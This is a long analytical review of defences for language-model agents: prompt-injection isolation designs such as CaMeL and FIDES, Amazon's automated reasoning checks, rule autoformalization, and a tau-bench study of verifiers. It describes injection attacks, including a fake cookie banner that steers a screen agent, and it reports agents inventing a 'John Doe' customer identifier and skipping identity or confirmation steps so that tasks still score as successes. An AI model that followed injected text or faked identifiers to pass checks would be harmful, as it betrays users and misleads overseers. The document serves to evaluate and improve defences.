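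Banking tasks often ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. The policy correctly blocks the resulting payment, because a real bill and a forged one have the same label. In another banking task, the user asked for a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent never read the transaction descriptions, which were untrusted, but it treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password. No policy forbade this, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

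In the security tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. However, Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were fitted to the attacks in advance. They also did not count attacks that altered text without changing the agent's steps or leaking confidential information, so the doctored schedule for the boss would not have counted.

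AgentDojo tasks are also fairly simple. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for them averaged 52 lines and about five tool calls. On AgentDyn, a different benchmark, CaMeL reportedly completed no tasks. The GAAP developers, who relay this result, think CaMeL failed because AgentDyn's tasks take several turns and go beyond the first request, which is all CaMeL's planner sees. GAAP can plan in several rounds, and on AgentDojo it did about as well as the undefended agent.

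### Agents that do less

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend giving up some generality so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
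|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what goes into the calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | Change a value, such as Bob's address |
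| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change a value, unless a policy catches it |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

The last design is meant to defend against a hostile user. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to grant a huge discount. The software turns the question into a database search, deletes the customer's message, and has the model answer from the search results alone.

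Map-reduce may be enough for an agent that sorts invoices. A separate model checks whether each file is an invoice, and another model emails the matching files to the accounting department. An attacker can get a malicious file classified as an invoice, but could do the same by sending a fake invoice.

Under an even blunter rule, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that this makes every plan secure by Dongol's standard, provided that each injection is a single call, when the model obeys an injection does not depend on the secrets, and the attacker cannot observe timing. The rule would also prevent an agent from replying to an email after reading it.

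### Plans for a computer screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents seem poorly suited to planning in advance because they look at a new screenshot after each click, and any screenshot may contain a hostile advertisement. The planner therefore writes branches in advance for whatever might appear. For example, the program queries a quarantined vision model about whether a cookie banner is visible, and the answer selects one of the branches. These programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of each program covered situations that did not arise in a given run.

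The paper's main claim is that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently solved without the defence, the protected agent solved 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. Extra attempts help a real user only if something can identify the successful one. Token use rose by a factor of 1.88. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, because it resends the whole history to the planner at every step.

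Attackers can still influence which branch of its plan such an agent follows. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner into an advertisement. The plan contained a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the fake one and landed on the attacker's site. Policies are hard to write for such agents because `click(x, y)` may close a window or delete a file depending on what is at that spot. The researchers ran their system without any policies and tried two other checks, but attacks got past both. One check compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and the other used a second vision model.

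*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a system whose defences include limiting web traffic to authorised sites. This would stop the click on the fake banner from reaching an unknown site, but a misleading button on an authorised site is harder to defend against. With up to five attempts per task, COBRA completed 36.8% of 361 tasks using GPT-5 as the planner and a small open model for vision, at 33 cents a task in fees. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, it completed 38.8%, at 63 cents a task.

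### Fewer questions for the user

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes PRUDENTIA, a planner designed to need human approval less often. It takes the labels and policies into account when it chooses a step, so it can avoid reading something that would later require it to ask for approval. The paper measures how often an agent needs approval as well as how many tasks it completes. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of AgentDojo tasks, slightly fewer than FIDES at 75.7%, but its score for human involvement was 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES (lower is better). With o3-mini and no human help, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% and FIDES 50.1%. Since tired users approve things they shouldn't, asking them less often may improve security as well as convenience.

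*CaMeLoT* (2026) moves some of the checking to before the program runs, so a plan that is bound to break a rule makes no tool calls. It reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo in this way. These early checks cannot inspect values that do not exist yet, such as the address that the quarantined model will find in Bob's meeting notes.

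## Amazon's automated reasoning checks and the translation of rules into logic

An execution gate checks what an agent does, but a chatbot can also do harm by telling a customer something false about the company's rules. Those rules are usually written in ordinary English in a handbook, which a gate cannot process. Amazon Web Services sells Automated Reasoning checks for this problem as part of its Bedrock Guardrails service. The software translates the handbook into logic once, then translates each of the chatbot's answers into the same logic. A program called a solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules.

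AWS announced a preview of automated reasoning checks in December 2024 and released the product in August 2025. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues later revised it under the same title. All but one of the people who wrote the revised version work for AWS.

### From a handbook to rules

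Suppose a company's handbook states that full-time employees with at least 12 months of service are entitled to paid parental leave, and that employees with less than 12 months are not. AWS's software splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. The rules are in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers that puts the operator first, so `(=> x y)` means "if x, then y". The leave policy might become:

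```
isFullTime        true/false   Whether the employee works full time
monthsOfService   number       Completed months of employment
isEntitled        true/false   Whether the employee can take paid parental leave

Rule 1: (=> (and isFullTime (>= monthsOfService 12)) isEntitled)
Rule 2: (=> (< monthsOfService 12) (not isEntitled))
```

If the model writes a malformed rule, the software returns it with the error message for correction. The software then combines the passages, merging variables that mean the same thing and renaming variables that share a name but differ in meaning. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

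People can then review the result, although the product does not require it. The software warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules. It also uses a fixed template to show each rule as an English sentence, so no language model can garble the rule at this step. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, customers also get a report that scores how well the rules cover the document and links each rule to the sentences it came from.

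Reviewers can also test the rules by having the solver generate situations that the rules allow, then deciding whether each could really happen. If the model had written `>` instead of `>=` in Rule 1, the rules would allow a full-time employee with exactly 12 months of service and no entitlement. A personnel manager would recognise that case as wrong, but only if the solver generated it.

In June 2026, AWS added workflows that refine the rules with less manual work. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

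### What the solver does

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. It returns values that make them true, or reports that the set is unsatisfiable if there are none. The "theories" are background rules, such as the rules of arithmetic by which 14 cannot be less than 12. One part of a typical solver tries combinations of true and false, while another checks whether any numbers fit each combination. Each conflict rules out many combinations at once, so the solver can cover every possible length of service without trying them one by one.

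Now suppose the chatbot writes, "You have worked here full time for 14 months, so you can take paid parental leave." A language model splits this into a premise P, which contains the facts that the answer assumes, and a conclusion C:

```
P: (and isFullTime (= monthsOfService 14))
C: isEntitled
```

The solver looks for a counterexample, a situation in which the rules and P are true but C is false:

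1. P sets `isFullTime` to true and `monthsOfService` to 14.
2. Since 14 is at least 12, Rule 1 requires `isEntitled` to be true.
3. A counterexample requires `isEntitled` to be false.

No situation meets both requirements, so C follows from the rules and the verdict is Valid. A second search, for a situation in which C is true, distinguishes the other verdicts from one another. To illustrate all the verdicts, suppose a later chapter of the handbook entitles adoptive parents to leave from their first day, and the software translates this into Rule 3, `(=> isAdopting isEntitled)`.

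| The chatbot's answer | Can the conclusion be false? | Can it be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have worked here full time for 14 months, so you can take leave" | No | Yes | Valid |
| "You have worked here for 8 months, so you can take leave" | Yes | No | Invalid |
| "You have worked here for 14 months, so you can take leave" | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| "You have worked here for 8 months and are adopting, so you can take leave" | No | No | Impossible |

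The Satisfiable answer left out whether the employee works full time. The software returns one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong, and the chatbot can use them to add the missing condition.

The answer judged Impossible was correct according to the handbook. Rule 2 should exempt adoptive parents, but it doesn't, so it contradicts Rule 3. This mistake also makes the Invalid verdict too strong, because an employee with 8 months of service might be adopting. An and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in the translation of an airline's refund policy. The policy begins by refusing refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The software had turned the opening sentence into an absolute rule.

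Three more verdicts cover answers that never reach this test because the text is too complex, has no counterpart among the policy's variables, or has an ambiguous translation. To detect ambiguity, the software has three language models translate the same answer and uses the solver to compare the results. By default, all three translations must agree.

In the paper's main example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this is not enough. With the ordinary senior discount, the visit costs $35.75. Buying $15 of park credits for $9 reduces the discount but lowers the total to about $35.34. The solver found this combination and returned Satisfiable, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid. A visitor would probably call the answer wrong, because she could choose to buy the credits. The rules treat her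 choice as an unknown fact, so the software does not mark the answer as wrong.

### What a Valid verdict leaves out

The solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premise, not whether the premise is true. The answer about 14 months is still Valid even if the personnel records show that the employee started 8 months ago. The check also ignores anything the variables do not capture. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". The claim may pass if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

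The solver always gives the same result for a given set of formulas, but language models translate the text into those formulas, and their translations can vary, so An and colleagues ran every test three times. The product returns its findings to the customer's own software and cannot block an answer itself. The customer's software decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

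### Ten false approvals in 1,689 decisions

An and colleagues tested the system on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They started with 391 labelled questions and answers from 59 documents. To get more wrong answers, they removed necessary conditions, flipped yes to no, or merged contradictory answers. The expanded set has 377 valid answers and 186 invalid ones. The system checked each answer three times, making 1,689 decisions in total, using translated policies that nobody had reviewed.

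The paper defines soundness as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The system made 10 wrong approvals, meaning Valid verdicts on answers that were not valid, for a score of 99.4%. It confirmed only 169 of the 1,131 decisions where the answer was valid, or 14.9%.

With the same mixture of answers and the same error rates, 10,000 answers would come out roughly as follows:

| | Answer is valid | Answer is not valid |
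|---|---|---|
| System confirms it | 1,000 | 60 |
| System does not confirm it | 5,700 | 3,240 |

The soundness is 1 − 60/10,000, or 99.4%. For someone relying on a confirmation, the relevant error rate is 60 out of the 1,060 confirmed answers, or about one in 18. The 8,940 unconfirmed answers raise the soundness score only by making the denominator larger. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%. Because about two thirds of the answers are valid, a checker that approved everything would score 67%.

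Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot's answers are valid. If 9,500 of the 10,000 answers were valid and the checker's error rates stayed the same, it would wrongly approve about 9 and score 99.9% without having improved. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of valid answers that the checker confirms. They chose the measure because companies that run chatbots wanted to know how likely a request is to result in a wrong approval.

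The comparison with other methods shows how much of the result comes from caution:

| Method | Soundness | Valid answers confirmed | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 |
| Amazon's checks, no repeated translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 |
| Three language-model judgements, all must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 |
| LINC, an earlier system that also translates into logic | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1 |
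| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistency between a model's responses | 93.0% | 86.3% | 118 |

Without repeated translation, the solver did about as well as three language-model judgements with no solver. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals by 63%, but it also cut correct approvals by 47%. LINC made even fewer wrong approvals, but it could not translate 696 of the 1,689 cases. These results do not show that logic greatly outperforms a panel of language models on this task. However, the solver gives a reason for each verdict that a reviewer can check against the handbook.

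An and colleagues argue that low recall (the share of valid answers confirmed) leads to "more deferrals, not more failures", because a chatbot can revise an unconfirmed answer or pass it to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of Valid verdicts from 9% to 46%, which still left more than half of the answers unconfirmed. The same checker graded the revisions, so some of the gain could come from wording that happens to pass. A test with 14 unanswerable questions suggests that this is not the main explanation. After up to ten rounds, the checker had approved an answer to one of the questions, while the other methods had approved answers to between 9 and 14. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

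In a small study of the airline's refund policy, human review raised the share of valid answers confirmed from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. Only 18 of the 62 test answers were not valid, so finding no wrong approvals is consistent with a true rate of up to about 15%. Reviewers had also used some of the tests while correcting the rules, though about a third were new. The work took several hours, partly because the policy was unclear. It offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but does not specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify.

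### The 99% in Amazon's publicity

AWS introduced the finished product in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). In June 2026, AWS still promised "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). AWS does not explain in either announcement how it measured this accuracy.

The closest figure in the paper is soundness, which is a different quantity. Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are right, which was 42.4% in the main test. Read literally, "detecting correct responses" describes recall, which was 14.9% in the main test and 45.5% for the reviewed airline policy. The words "up to" allow for a better result on some other policy, and AWS may have unpublished test results. But the advertisement would badly mislead a customer who expects the product to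 confirm 99 out of 100 correct answers. The paper supports the narrower claim that the product rarely approves a wrong answer.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) describes the preview as giving "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. The solver can prove that one formula follows from others, but it cannot prove that the formulas match the handbook and the answer.

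### Well formed and wrong

A parser can check that a formula is grammatical, but not that it has the intended meaning. The Planetarium benchmark measured this gap on planning problems, such as how to stack a set of blocks. Models translated English descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes a starting position and a goal for a planning program. GPT-4o's translations were well formed in 96.1% of cases but correct in meaning in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues still cite these two accuracy figures in their 2026 survey as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

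Newer systems score much higher on other tests. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates English into a temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, and reports accuracies of 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered datasets. The filtering matters because it removed 48% of the data, after the researchers found ambiguities and inconsistencies in the existing benchmarks. For driving law, the main obstacle was vocabulary, since a translator cannot express a rule about yielding, for example, if the formal language has no term for it.

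*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies wrong translations that a solver's verdict cannot expose. Suppose again that the model wrote `>` instead of `>=` in Rule 1. The answer about 14 months gets the verdict Valid under either version, and both proofs are sound. As with the $500 refund limit, comparing the two versions would expose the mistake, but only if somebody already had the correct one. Lean, the proof checker that AWS used for Cedar, has the same limitation because it will accept a valid proof of a wrongly stated theorem.

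### Translating more than once

Researchers have tried several ways to check a translation without a correct version to compare it with. The simplest is to translate the text several times and look for disagreement, as Amazon's product does with each answer. NeuroSTAR applies the same idea to rules. Several language models write candidate formulas, and the software finds where the formulas differ in meaning and uses those differences to guide the models toward a common formula. This can catch mistakes that appear in only some of the translations, but it misses a mistake that all the models make in the same way.

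In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then have a solver compare the two formulas. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. On the first attempt, the two formulas matched for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When Claude handled the whole process, including finding and repairing the faulty step, the match rate rose to about 85% in both areas.

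The two formulas can match even when the translation is wrong. If the first translation of the leave policy drops the words "full-time", the English version will probably omit them too, and the second formula will match the first. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the original rules with the English versions. It flagged contradictory or unrelated content in about 16% of the rules whose formulas matched and 28% of those whose formulas did not. The model is unreliable on legal text, so these rates are rough. The rules that were hard to repair often contained exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depend on another fact.

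### Learned checks of meaning

Another approach is to train a language model to judge translations. Singh and colleagues collected problems with reference formulas and used a solver to label each candidate translation as equivalent to the reference or not. They then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to predict that label from the English text and the candidate alone. The training data included deliberately damaged formulas, such as ones with a reversed comparison, so the model had to learn to detect small changes.

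The researchers measured how often a checker gives a correct translation a higher score than an incorrect one, where guessing would score 0.5. On 950 translations, the trained model scored 0.961, and a method based on agreement among five samples scored 0.863. A method that uses only the solver's verdict scores exactly 0.5 on pairs with the same verdict. On a smaller set of 488, the trained model scored 0.950, and translating back into English scored 0.578. About a third of the 950 translations came from problems whose text also appeared in the training data, but removing them lowered the trained model's score only slightly, to 0.955.

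The trained model can therefore catch mistakes that leave the verdict unchanged. But it is a statistical filter, so it will miss some errors. It also learned to match the reference formulas, including any mistakes in them.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses two checks on rules that a language model drafts in Cedar, the permission language used at Amazon's gate. A deterministic parser first rejects contradictory rules and rules that have no effect. Another language model then checks whether the remaining rules match the original instructions, and the drafting model revises them until both checks pass. Only the second check covers the rules' meaning, and it is statistical.

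### Ordering the candidates by strictness

Sometimes a company does not need an exact translation. If it enforces a rule that is slightly too strict, it may refuse some legitimate requests, but it will not allow a forbidden one. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026), who both work at AWS, use this difference to make translation errors produce rules that are too strict rather than too lenient.

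They take the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" and have a language model produce several candidate formulas. The two strictest require the two computers to prove their identities to each other. One of these also requires a signed token that authorises payments, and the other also requires an approved network address. A weaker candidate requires only the mutual proof of identity, and the weakest accepts any valid credentials. A solver arranges these candidates in an entailment graph, in which each arrow points from a stricter formula to a looser one that it implies.

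The search starts from a strict candidate that satisfies the requirement and tries to move to a looser one. At each step, a language model checks only whether the extra cases allowed by the looser formula still satisfy the requirement. Suppose a card-industry standard requires the company to have proof of authorisation for payments. The candidate with the signed token meets the standard. Dropping the token would admit requests without that proof, so the search should stop at this candidate.

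If the language model wrongly rejects a step, the company gets an unnecessarily strict rule, and only a wrongly accepted step can make the rule too loose. Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that if the model never accepts a wrong step, the chosen formula is safe to enforce, however poor the candidates are.

In 20 cases judged by experts, the method always chose a safe formula. Choosing the most common formula gave an unsafe result in 25% of cases, and having a model choose the candidate most consistent with the others did so in 10%. To test whether the graph made the difference, the researchers had the same model judge each candidate separately. This approach gave an unsafe result in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. On 152 further requirements, a language model flagged suspicious choices made with the graph, and the researchers confirmed three as unsafe. They inspected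 only the flagged cases, so there may be more unsafe choices.

### Questions for the people who wrote the rules

None of these methods can recover an intention that the text does not express. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether the airline's refund after a five-hour delay covers passengers who took the flight. Software can make that decision easier by finding a case where the possible readings give different answers. When two translations differ, Amazon's checks show both, along with a situation that fits only one of them. Acar and Goldweber's method can also search in the opposite direction, for the strictest formula that the requirement implies. The situations where that formula and the safe one differ are still unsettled, and those are the ones to ask the user about.

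A question like this can resolve an ambiguity that automatic comparison can only detect, provided that one of the candidates contains the intended reading and the person answers carefully. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that people who must validate specifications and settle ambiguities become the weakest link. His main concern is programmers who let a language model write their code and accept every change it suggests. A personnel department has more reason to read its leave rules carefully, because it can review them once and use them for thousands of answers. Even so, reviewers of the 274-page document would have to read 1,467 rules.

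## The verifier tax experiment on airline and retail agents

Even when a rule is correct and the gate enforces it, the agent has to find a permitted way to help the customer after a refusal. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how often two small language models manage this. They put a checking step in front of the models' tool calls and measured the share of tasks that ended correctly without a broken rule, which was below 5% in most settings. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential single-study finding in the research they reviewed, but the study's tables give little sign that the checking caused the low share.

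### Customer service with a rulebook

The experiment uses τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as cancelling a flight, and reveals details only as the conversation requires them. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. In the 50 airline tasks, customers book, change or cancel flights and ask for refunds. In the 115 retail tasks, they change orders, return goods or update addresses. For example, the policies require the agent to identify the customer and to get explicit confirmation before an irreversible transaction.

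At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state, and in some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for required text. It does not check the steps the agent took, so an agent that skips the identity check can still get full marks.

LeanGuard's tests used τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to the original τ-bench that Sah and colleagues used. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released corrected tasks as τ³-bench in March 2026 and now mark the original version as outdated. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in four domains.

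### Three designs

Sah and colleagues compared three ways of running the same model, all with the policy in the agent's prompt:

- **Tool-Calling** has no check. The model proposes a tool call and the software executes it.
- **Triad** uses the model in three roles. A planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the tool call or reply, and a verifier approves or rejects it using general criteria.
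- **Triad-Safety** works in the same way, but the verifier's prompt also contains rules from the policy.

After a rejection, the actor receives the reason and tries again. If the verifier rejects three proposals in one turn, the software accepts the last one anyway.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants a full refund for a flight she says she booked ten hours ago. The airline's records show that she bought a basic economy ticket without insurance more than 24 hours ago, and the policy does not allow the agent to refund it. The agent proposes the refund anyway, and the verifier rejects it and cites the rule. The agent then explains the rule to the customer and, when she insists, transfers her to a human. This is the correct outcome because the booking should not have changed.

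The models were GPT-OSS-20B, with about 20 billion parameters, and GLM-4-9B, with about 9 billion. Each combination of model and design attempted every task three times, for a total of 2,970 episodes (165 tasks × 3 designs × 2 models × 3 attempts). Conversations could last up to 15 turns with GPT-OSS-20B and up to 30 with GLM-4-9B.

### Safe and unsafe success

The study divides the success rate into two parts:

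success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

An episode is an unsafe success if the database ends up correct but the agent broke a rule along the way. Sah and colleagues looked for three kinds of violation: changing data before identifying the customer, making an irreversible transaction without confirmation, and using invented identifiers. They labelled the violations with a deterministic script and cross-checked the labels with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test.

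Suppose a customer wants to cancel an order for a lamp, and an agent handles the request four times:

| What the agent does | Final database | Rule broken? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the customer, gets confirmation and cancels the order | Correct | No | Safe success |
| Cancels the order without asking for confirmation | Correct | Yes | Unsafe success |
| Follows the procedure but cancels a different order | Wrong | No | Failure |
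| Refuses to help | Wrong | No | Failure |

The success rate is 50%, and half of those successes are safe. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) also scores success separately from procedure on τ-bench, and it adds an audit of what agents tell customers about the policy.

The next table gives the success rates from the experiment, with the safe success rates in brackets, all in percent.

| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
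|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 (0.0) | 25.3 (0.7) | 23.3 (0.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 (0.0) | 20.0 (0.0) | 21.5 (0.6) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 (0.7) | 26.0 (5.3) | 25.3 (4.7) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 (2.6) | 5.5 (4.4) | 5.5 (2.9) |

Safe success was below 5% in eleven of the twelve cases, including all four without a verifier. Triad-Safety never had a lower safe success rate than Tool-Calling. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, safe successes rose from one to seven out of 150 episodes. Overall success was slightly higher with Triad-Safety in three rows and lower in one, so these figures do not show the "persistent reduction in task success rate" that Sah and colleagues, on the conference page, call the verifier tax.

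The refund example also conflicts with the table. It is a safe success by GPT-OSS-20B on an airline task with Triad-Safety, but the table reports a safe success rate of 0.0% for that combination. One safe success in 150 episodes would appear as 0.7%. Either the example comes from a run outside the main experiment, or the script labelled it unsafe.

### What the 94% counts

The paper's abstract says that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, while the introduction and conclusion refer to 94% of episodes. The figure is a share of proposed actions, because the detailed results define the rate as the probability that the verifier stops a non-compliant proposal before it runs. They give 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. For the same model and tasks, the paper lists 188 interventions with Triad and 157 with Triad-Safety, over 345 episodes each. Even if every intervention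 occurred in a different episode, they would cover at most 54% of episodes.

### Invented customers

The most common violation was using invented identifiers, which occurred in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes and 68.9% of GLM-4-9B's airline episodes. In one example, a customer wants to change a delivery address but hesitates to share personal details and asks for another way to verify their identity. The agent searches for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search gives it access to an account, and the benchmark scores the task as a success. A real shop's search should return nothing for a made-up customer, and the paper does not explain why this search worked.

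That agent had no verifier, but the verifier's instructions would have allowed the search. They require the verifier to approve any tool that searches for a customer, because the agent can't identify anyone without searching, but they don't require the name and postcode to come from the customer. Once the search has returned an account, a later change to that account can look as if the agent had identified its owner.

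The 94.1% almost certainly leaves these searches out. Across the two designs with a verifier, more than 600 of GPT-OSS-20B's 690 retail episodes must have contained an invented identifier. If each had counted as a missed proposal, a 94.1% interception rate would have required more than 9,000 rejections. The paper reports only 2,414 runs of consecutive rejections across both models and both kinds of task, and over 95% of these runs were a single rejection.

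This is a failure of faithful specification, because the policy was meant to establish who the customer was, but the verifier's rule only required a search. Sah and colleagues propose "Strict Grounding Gates", in which ordinary code rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. The gate would also have to accept details the customer typed, since the first search starts from those. Sah and colleagues did not test the idea, which resembles CaMeL's tags.

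### After a rejection

The study defines recovery as the share of episodes with at least one intervention that still end in success. The abstract reports a range from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks to near 0% on retail tasks. For that model, the near-zero figure is based on three cases, none of which succeeded. A separate column for policy rejections lists about 17% for GPT-OSS-20B and 6% for GLM-4-9B on retail tasks, close to each model's overall success rate there.

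Pooling both models and both kinds of task gives a similar picture:

| What happened in the episode | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rejection or tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

Episodes whose only trouble was a rejection succeeded almost as often as those with no trouble. This comparison does not isolate the effect of a rejection, because the verifier may have intervened more often in certain tasks. But it suggests that recovery was low mostly because these models rarely succeeded at all. Sah and colleagues write that agents looped or stalled after nearly 85% of interventions. Since most runs of consecutive rejections ended after one, the agents usually found something the verifier would accept and then failed to complete the task.

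The clearest drawback was the extra computation. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling, and 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from 32,500 tokens per episode to 90,100 with Triad-Safety. Some of the increase came from the planner, but the study didn't test a verifier without a planner, so the planner's share is unknown. A gate that evaluates rules in ordinary code, like Amazon's Cedar engine, uses no tokens for the check.

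### A language model as the gate

The verifier in this experiment is the same language model as the actor with different instructions, so it can misread a rule in the same way, and its verdicts are not guaranteed to be correct. The gate also opens after three rejections, which would disqualify the design as a reference monitor. This had almost no effect on the results, since it happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, and treating all 28 as failures would have removed one success.

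In the experiment, small models checked their own proposals, so it did not test a deterministic gate. LeanGuard's tests on τ²-bench come closer, and task completion there barely fell when agents received feedback. Soteria, which verifies plans before execution, also has a result that runs counter to the experiment's.

More capable models might recover better, as Sah and colleagues acknowledge. On the same 50 airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports success rates of 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 30% for GPT-5, both released in August 2025. The leaderboard used different software around the models, so its figures are only roughly comparable with those of Sah and colleagues.

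A more basic problem with the benchmark is that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing, because the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that ends every conversation immediately succeeds on 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks. Such an agent breaks no rules, so its safe success rate on airline tasks would also be 38%, far above that of any design in the experiment. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks from the benchmark's successor and found that on some of them the grader still cannot distinguish a correct run from doing nothing.

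The simulated customers add more uncertainty. Sah and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to play them and let its answers vary at random. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared simulated customers with people from four countries on τ-bench retail tasks and found that the simulation was not robust.

Results in the verifier study also varied widely between experiments. With a limit of 15 turns, GPT-OSS-20B completed 20.0% to 21.5% of retail tasks in the main experiment but only 3.2% in a separate test of longer conversations. Sah and colleagues say the two results are not directly comparable because the simulated customers varied independently, but the gap of about 17 points is much larger than any difference between the designs. In the separate test, raising the limit to 30 turns increased success to 5.2%, and raising it further, to as many as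 80, brought no additional gain.

### How a systematic review uses the finding

Dantas and colleagues reviewed research on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. They searched six databases in May 2026 with eight sets of search terms, screened 71 records by title and abstract, read 47 in full and included 38 studies. They followed the PRISMA 2020 guidelines for reporting systematic reviews.

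They rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from clinical research for judging how likely a reported figure is to be close to the true one. Each claim started at High and lost a level for each weakness found: study limitations, conflicting results, settings too far from real use, or imprecision. Seven claims ended at Very Low, including the review's finding on translating rules into planning language, and two at Moderate. The verifier tax claim fell three levels to Very Low because of study limitations, a single simulated benchmark, and the lack of a second study. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low, so a stricter reader would also lower the two Moderate ratings.

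The rating suits the evidence, but the review words the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate), and SSR did not fall in any of the four comparisons between Tool-Calling and Triad-Safety. Dantas and colleagues also write that agents invent identifiers when the legitimate path is blocked, but the John Doe agent did so with no verifier to block it.

They hypothesise that blocking might make an agent's behaviour worse because the model may have seen few refusals in training. Each refusal would then put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another mistake. A standard result in imitation learning is that, when errors compound in this way, an error rate of ε per step can produce mistakes proportional to T²ε over T steps, instead of Tε. No study in the review tests this hypothesis.

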